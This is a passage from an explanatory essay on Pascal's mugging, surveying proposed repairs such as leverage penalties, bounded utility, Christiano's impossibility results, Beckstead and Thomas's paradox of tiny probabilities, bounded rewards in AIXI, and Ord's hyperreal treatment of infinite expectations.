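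Looking around a room can provide that much evidence. At face value, only about 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries belong to creatures with organic bodies, so having such a body on Earth is a rare enough experience for a person to identify who they are from it. To believe that they are also among 10,000 people who made a major contribution to saving that future, they need a further factor of 10^7, or about 23 bits. Almost all the improbability comes from being an early human. If simulations of early Earth are common, a person's likely influence is smaller, but the leverage penalty does not by itself imply that such simulations are common.

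*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also objects that a leverage penalty is absurdly pessimistic about global warming. Because warming may affect trillions of future people, the penalty would set the initial probability that humanity can do anything about it at around one in a trillion. But that is only a 40-bit penalty, and it applies before the agent has learned when and where it lives.

### Paying without believing

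An agent may pay the mugger even if it can never believe him. Suppose the sky opens, and this is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he is not. The probability that he will save 3↑↑↑3 lives rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3, and multiplying by the stakes gives a billion expected lives. An offer of 3↑↑↑4 lives would be worth the same, because the number of lives cancels, leaving only the strength of the evidence.

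This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty. If the story also takes 332 bits to specify, the same evidence raises the expected value only to about 10^−91 of a life, and the agent keeps its money. The agent would need about 332 bits of evidence for the offer to be worth one expected life.

Yudkowsky found the leverage calculation more sensible than flat refusal but still "a bit suspicious", since the agent pays while almost certain that doing so accomplishes nothing. He would prefer to revise the prior itself. An agent with accurate priors should almost never assign 10^−100 to a hypothesis specific enough to write down and then see evidence favouring it by 10^10 to one. If this happens, he thinks the agent should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the original estimate was a mistake, rather than simply update to 10^−90. He admitted that he had not fully specified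 this step and called the problem "wide-open".

### Whether imagined evidence should count

Alex Mennen argued on the forum LessWrong in 2017 that people do not hold leverage priors. Suppose the mugger opens the sky, then adds that if his story is true, so is an unrelated and fairly unlikely claim. A third party later offers a bet on that claim at long odds. Mennen expects that most people would think they had learned something useful about the bet. An agent with a leverage prior would ignore the mugger's remark, because it would still be practically certain that his story was false.

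Yudkowsky could accept this, since he too would abandon the tiny prior once the sky had opened. Mennen next argues that Yudkowsky therefore cannot hold that prior before the sky opens. Suppose a person would give the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of being honest after seeing the sky open, and currently puts the chance of seeing that at 10^−12. By the rules of probability, the mugger's present chance of being honest is at least 10^−15. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, this is more than enough to justify paying five dollars even if the sky has not opened.

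Yudkowsky had the mugger make a similar argument. He answered that an agent with limited computing power may be incoherent in this way. Someone might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then see a lemma that implies it and become 90% confident. Similarly, he could learn from real evidence that his prior had been wrong, but not from being asked to imagine that evidence.

Mennen replies that merely thinking of the lemma is enough to change the first estimate, and that anyone who has worked through the thought experiment has already thought of it. He also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that he had to give most hypotheses minute probabilities to keep the total from exceeding 1. Mennen says that, by Yudkowsky's own estimate of what a brain can process, a person can consider far fewer than 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses, so keeping the total within 1 never forces a probability below 10^−(10^26).

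Mennen's argument is difficult to answer. If an agent assigns the mugger's claim a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3, the chance that evidence will ever justify raising it to 10^−15 is at most 10^15/3↑↑↑3. An agent that plans to reconsider if the sky opens thinks such an increase is far more likely than that. It must therefore either give up that plan or admit that its present probability is high enough for the mugging to work.

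One blogger replied that he would need no leverage penalty to refuse a mugger in an alley who offers no evidence and pay one who tears open the sky. He reasoned that paying for unsupported claims encourages more people to make them, while someone who can tear open the sky has little reason to lie for five dollars. A commenter objected that if every life counts equally, even a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people outweighs the harm of attracting false muggers.

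### Policies for many copies

Mennen also described a hypothesis whose probability the leverage penalty does not reduce. In it, there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of an agent, and a Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary person approaches one of them. If that copy refuses to pay, he kills all the others, none of whom ever has a similar experience. Mennen thinks an agent should use updateless decision theory, which means choosing in advance the policy with the best expected results and following it. Because the policy applies to every copy, the agent does not need to be the one the Matrix Lord approaches, so the hypothesis keeps its full weight of 2^−K. If the hypothesis is true, a policy of paying saves almost 3↑↑↑3 lives.

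Readers answered that the agent must also consider a universe with 3↑↑↑3 copies and no Matrix Lords, in which ordinary liars approach perhaps one copy in ten billion. If the agent's policy is to pay, an enormous number of copies in that universe lose five dollars each. If a life is worth ten million dollars, paying is worthwhile only if the Matrix Lord universe is at least one twenty-quadrillionth as probable as the universe of liars. A complexity penalty of a few hundred bits puts it far below that threshold.

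In a follow-up, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen called this a good point but showed that it does not settle the matter. The agent must also consider a universe with (3↑↑↑3)^2 copies, in which 3↑↑↑3 of them each meet a Matrix Lord who controls 3↑↑↑3 others. Including this universe favours paying. Adding a universe with (3↑↑↑3)^2 copies and only liars favours refusing, adding one with (3↑↑↑3)^3 copies and many more Matrix Lords favours paying again, and so on. Mennen compares the result to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge. He withdrew his earlier suggestion that an agent that values every life equally should pay, because the answer depends on where the agent stops adding universes.

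The leverage penalty fails here. The chance of being one particular copy among N is 1/N, but a policy that covers all N copies multiplies this by N, which cancels the penalty.

The problem arises even if no one holds a special position. Another commenter observed that if 3↑↑↑3 people can exist, they can also make 3↑↑↑3 ordinary decisions about what to eat. If those people reason alike, the choice of a sandwich has stakes as large as the mugger's. The leverage penalty lowers the chance that one person decides everyone's fate, but it does not limit the value of a universe as a whole. Under a 2^−K prior, the expected number of people is still infinite.

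Yudkowsky's picture of a world that would justify both penalties does limit that value. He imagined a multiverse in which every program's universe exists and has a 2^−K share of reality, divided among all its causal nodes. In his follow-up, Mennen agrees that expected utility would converge if the importance of an experience depended on its share of a finite total. But he sees no strong reason to believe that reality comes in such shares, and without them he cannot see why an experience should matter less in one place than in another. Under Yudkowsky's picture, if the shares are equal, each of N people has 1/N of their universe's importance, so a universe of 3↑↑↑3 happy people is worth no more than an equally simple universe with one.

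## Repairs that limit utility or change the decision rule

A bounded utility function limits what the mugger can offer, whatever prior the agent has. Suppose no outcome has a utility above M or below −M. For any action,

|Σ p × U| ≤ Σ p × |U| ≤ M × Σ p ≤ M,

because the probabilities add up to no more than 1. Every expected utility is therefore finite, and the order in which the agent adds the terms makes no difference. This is true even under a 2^−K prior, so the agent needs no leverage penalty to make the sum converge.

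A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* sketched one such function. The agent rates each person's happiness in each short stretch of time from −1 to 1 and picks a tiny positive number h. Overall utility is then

(1/h) × tanh(sum of atanh(h × rating)).

The function tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1, and atanh is its inverse. For modest populations the result is very close to the sum of the ratings, but it never reaches 1/h.

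Another reader worried that an agent with bounded utility would rather cure a million cancer patients and receive a dollar than cure a million and one patients. This doesn't happen if the agent adds up the value of everything in an outcome and then compresses the total, because compression keeps outcomes in the same order. The bound then changes only the agent's choices between gambles.

### How high the bound can be

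Suppose the agent's present utility is u, and paying the mugger costs c and raises the chance of the best possible outcome by p. The agent pays if

p × (M − u) > c.

If a life is worth ten million dollars, the five dollars the mugger demands are worth 5 × 10^−7 of a life. An agent that gives the mugger's story a probability of 10^−100 refuses if it has less than 5 × 10^93 lives' worth of utility left to gain, but it pays if its utility is bounded at a googolplex lives.

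The bound also determines how many remote hypotheses can affect a decision. Utility can change by at most 2M, so under a complexity penalty, no single hypothesis longer than about log₂(2M/c) bits can outweigh a cost of c. For a cost of five dollars, the limit is about 188 bits if M is 10^50 lives, and more than a googol bits if M is a googolplex.

Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, which can influence an agent with bounded utility more than a promise can. An agent near the top of its utility range has little to gain from a promise but almost 2M to lose from a threat.

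### Whether human values have a bound

Mennen, who criticised the leverage penalty, thinks people's preferences show that their utility is bounded. He imagines a choice between a civilisation of 10^100 people living long, happy lives and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If every life counts equally, the gamble has ten times the expected value. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the guaranteed civilisation.

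That would count against valuing every life equally, but the sure civilisation is also better under some unbounded utility functions, such as the logarithm of the number of lives. If utility is the square root of that number, the two options are equally good.

Mennen uses the mugging to argue that people's utility is bounded. An agent with unbounded utility will give up a fixed sum for any nonzero chance of a good enough outcome, but people refuse the mugger however much he offers. The conclusion follows only if the probability doesn't fall as the offer grows. Someone whose prior includes a leverage penalty could have unbounded utility and still refuse every offer, so the argument depends on Mennen's earlier case that people don't hold such priors.

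A bound on utility need not affect ordinary choices. Mennen is sympathetic to the point that any smooth utility function is close to a straight line over small changes. If people can influence only a small part of a vast universe, saving 20,000 birds is still worth about ten times as much as saving 2,000.

### What the axioms of expected utility allow

Expected utility theory gives only limited support to unbounded utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain axioms ranks gambles by the expectation of some utility function. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given and covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. An agent with a Solomonoff-style prior considers infinitely many outcomes for every action, so the theorem does not imply that it should rank actions by expected utility.

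Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms yield both probabilities and utilities, and they cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Peter Fishburn later proved that they also force utility to be bounded. The reason is Savage's seventh axiom. If an agent likes gamble A at least as much as every possible outcome of gamble B, the axiom requires the agent to like A at least as much as B itself.

If utility had no upper bound, someone could construct a St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2^n units of utility with probability 1/2^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite and the gamble is better than any single outcome. Suppose A and B are two such gambles, identical except that A pays one unit more in some event of positive probability. Each gamble is better than every outcome of the other, so the seventh axiom makes the agent indifferent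 between them. But the other axioms require the agent to prefer A because of the extra unit.

Changing Savage's axioms can remove the requirement that utility be bounded. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) does this with a condition called truncation-continuity, and its version can handle normal distributions and any other distribution with a finite mean. A LessWrong proposal, *utility need not be bounded*, attributes the requirement to a defect in how the usual axioms treat infinite games, and modifies Savage's system to permit both bounded and unbounded utility functions. These results make unbounded utility consistent with reasonable axioms when expectations are finite, but an unbounded, computable utility function does not have finite expectations under a Solomonoff-style prior.

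### Christiano's impossibility results

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed on LessWrong that the trouble arises even without a utility function. He considers only an agent's preferences between lotteries and makes three assumptions:

1. The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. Starting from some outcome X₀, there is an endless series of better outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would swap X₁ for an even chance of X₂ or X₀, swap X₂ for an even chance of X₄ or X₀, and so on.
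3. Replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Suppose that, for every n, an agent prefers an even chance of X₀ or Xₙ₊₁ to a certain Xₙ. A lottery gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Replacing each Xₙ with that even chance gives a new lottery, which the agent must prefer. But the new lottery also gives X₀ with probability 1/2. X₁ gets half of X₀'s old probability, which is 1/4, X₂ gets half of X₁'s, which is 1/8, and so on. The two lotteries are identical, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

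If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker version of the third assumption is enough. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries all worse than X₀ is worse than X₀, and likewise for better. Christiano alternates good and bad outcomes, making each more than twice as important as the one before and again halving the probability at each step. If he pairs each good outcome with the bad one after it, every pair is worse than X₀. But he can also leave the first good outcome on its own and pair each bad outcome with the good one after it, which makes every part better than X₀. The weaker assumption then implies that the same lottery is both worse and better than X₀.

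One commenter replied that unbounded utility is safe as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough. The agent could consider only lotteries with finite expectations. Any finite mixture of these also has a finite expectation, and the agent never has to rank the lottery in Christiano's proof. The commenter also noted that a Solomonoff-style prior does not meet this condition, because some of the programs it includes are St Petersburg gambles.

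Christiano answered that his own beliefs about the world seem to diverge in the same way when he tries to estimate the number of happy people. He had turned against unbounded utility after trying to work out the value of speeding up technological progress. He found no sensible way to get a coherent answer if value is proportional to population.

Other readers suggested considering only finitely many outcomes at a time. Christiano objected that parents deciding how to raise a child already face an infinite mixture if the child may later face any of infinitely many decisions. He thought someone committed to unbounded utility might do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He later became more sympathetic to giving up the third assumption instead.

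### The devil's deals

An agent with bounded utility has to refuse some gambles that look excellent. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket good for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one good for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but works with probability below 10^−21.

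Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks any sure payoff below an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite one. Under a timid theory, sometimes no increase in the size of a payoff makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility function has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't.

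Suppose the dying person's utility for y extra years is y/(y + 1,000), which never reaches 1. She accepts six trades, which leave her with a ticket that gives her a million years with probability 0.994. A million years has a utility of 0.999001. The next trade would multiply her chance of survival by 0.999, so even a payoff with a utility of 1 would not justify it. She therefore turns down ten million years and every larger offer.

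Near the bound, further lives also count for almost nothing. With the tanh function, once the sum of ratings reaches 10/h, another happy moment adds about eight billionths as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if many happy lives in remote galaxies have already brought the total close to the bound, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would have only trivial value. They find it implausible that events nobody can influence should matter so much to what people do here.

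They also describe a machine that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can change it so that, whenever it would have saved 1,000, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 and a 1% chance of saving 999. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. A timid theory can rank the original machine at least as high as this one. If it does, and if preferences are transitive, some change was not an improvement, even though it was 99 times as likely to multiply the number of lives saved by ten as to reduce it by one.

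Bounding utility can also make a remote hypothesis determine a decision. In another of their examples, the historians of a utopia cannot rule out that the records are false and the past was terrible. If the records are true, the world's value is already near the upper bound, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility may therefore prefer an action that helps only a few people, and only if the records are false.

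A lower bound on utility is harder to accept than an upper one, because further years of misery do not seem to become less bad. An agent near its lower bound will risk vastly more suffering for a slightly better chance of avoiding it altogether.

Recklessness also has severe problems. For any reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, Beckstead and Thomas construct a version of the St Petersburg gamble that is better, according to the theory, than each of its possible outcomes. Recklessness also implies the conclusion of Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of some finite reward is better than a sure payoff, the same chance of an infinite reward must be at least as good, so a reckless agent prefers any chance of heaven to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas do not settle on one answer, although they are not inclined to give up transitivity.

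For an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior, recklessness is a worse problem than timidity. A reckless agent with a computable utility function cannot use expected utility to compare its untried actions at all, whereas a timid agent makes some choices that look wrong.

### Bounded rewards in AIXI

AIXI's utility is a discounted sum of rewards, γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …, where rₖ is the reward in cycle k and γₖ is the weight on that cycle. This utility cannot exceed the largest possible reward times the sum of the weights, which is finite.

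If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the rewards after a given cycle are together worth no more than one full reward in that cycle. A mugger who wants AIXI to give up a hundredth of a full reward now must therefore convince it that paying raises its chance of a perfect future by at least one percentage point, though slower discounting would let him promise more.

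In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter let utility be any continuous function of the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions, instead of a sum of rewards. Continuity means that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities are close. More exactly, the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share the first n cycles of a given history must both approach that history's utility as n grows.

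Continuity implies boundedness because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions in each cycle, which makes the space of histories compact. Suppose utility had no upper bound, and choose a history with utility above 1, another above 2, and so on. Infinitely many of these must share the same first cycle, infinitely many of those must share the same second cycle, and so on. The shared cycles form a single history, and among the histories that match it for any given number of cycles, some have arbitrarily high utility. Its own utility is finite, so the function cannot be continuous at that history. The same argument rules out utility with no lower bound. It also covers histories that end, which Wyeth and Hutter allow, because there are only finitely many histories of each length.

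A bounded utility function alone does not guarantee that the agent has a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the cycle in which it first presses a button. Utility never exceeds 1, but waiting one more cycle is always better, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Requiring the utility function to be continuous excludes this case, because the history in which the agent never presses the button has utility 0, while histories that match it until a very late press have utilities close to 1.

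### Ignoring very small probabilities

Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, changes the decision rule without limiting utility. He argues that expected utility makes sense for a single gamble because an agent that takes many similar gambles will get roughly the average result. Suppose a mugger offers 10^100 happy lives with a probability of 10^−21. Someone who accepted one such offer every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion trades and have a 0.999999999998 chance of never winning.

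Sotala therefore suggests ignoring the probability of an event if the agent expects the event to happen less than once across all the deals of that kind it will make in its lifetime. He recognizes that a threshold of one is probably too high, since people who followed it would not wear seat belts. He adds a risk-aversion parameter that can lower the threshold, but has no principled way to set it.

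Commenters found further problems with ignoring small probabilities. If an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases, the agent ignores each disease but not the combined risk of getting at least one. A person who lives for 80 years ignores a catastrophe that happens on average every 80.01 years, but could devote their life to preventing one that happens on average every 79.99 years. Another commenter proposed a lottery that pays 9,999 ticket holders a dollar each and charges the remaining one $20,000. People who ignore small probabilities would take the tickets, at an average loss of about a dollar per ticket.

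A threshold makes expected utility finite, because at most 1/ε mutually exclusive hypotheses can have probability at least ε. But which outcomes the agent ignores depends on how it divides up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas note that ten years of happy life can unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with probability below the threshold, so an agent that lists them separately would ignore even a 50% chance of those ten years. With a 2^−K prior, the choice of programming language can also move a hypothesis across the threshold.

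One repair of the rule ranks an action's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties. The agent cuts off a fixed share of probability at each end, so dividing the outcomes more finely no longer affects its choices. The problem at the threshold remains, because creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. If the threshold is 0.00001 and utility is unbounded, the agent will still give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

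### Infinite expectations

One could instead accept that some expectations are infinite and try to compare them. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) does this with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitesimal ones. It represents a sum by the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which defines the infinite number ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then 2ω, exactly twice as large.

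Ord values the St Petersburg gamble by going through the utility levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, adding each one's contribution. Only 2, 4, 8 and the later powers of 2 contribute, so the running totals begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, and the gamble is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. A half chance of the gamble is worth half as much. Under ordinary expected utility, both are worth +∞, so neither ranks above the other.

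The value depends on the order of addition. Adding the contributions toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or ω, which is infinitely larger than log₂ ω. Some sums also depend on the choice of ultrafilter, which specifies which infinite sets of positions in a sequence determine its value. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals −ω/2 under some ultrafilters and ω/2 + 1/2 under others. Ord treats a comparison as settled only if it has the same result under every ultrafilter, so whether this sum is positive is indeterminate. For the same reason, the comparison between paying and refusing could be indeterminate for an agent that faces both unbounded threats and unbounded promises.

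Ord thinks bounding utility to avoid infinities has a serious drawback, because it changes people's values even in finite cases. With a bound, the value of creating another happy life depends on how many others will exist. But his own method also violates a standard principle, because it values a St Petersburg gamble above any payoff the gamble can produce. Someone who trades a sure outcome worth log₂ ω for the gamble is therefore certain to regret it. Ord's best guess is that the principle should be given up in infinite cases.

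Hyperreal expectations do not help with the mugger's original offer. When a sum has an ordinary finite value, its hyperreal value differs from it at most infinitesimally, so a 10^−100 chance of saving a googolplex lives is still worth far more than five dollars. Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical, in that it ranks any ordinary chance of an infinitely valuable outcome, however small, above every finite outcome. He also notes that Bostrom's mugging raises a similar problem with finite values. He suspects the answer is that morality can demand only so much, so people may sometimes choose the worse option. Pascal could then keep his wallet without doing wrong, but an agent built to maximise expected utility would still hand it over.
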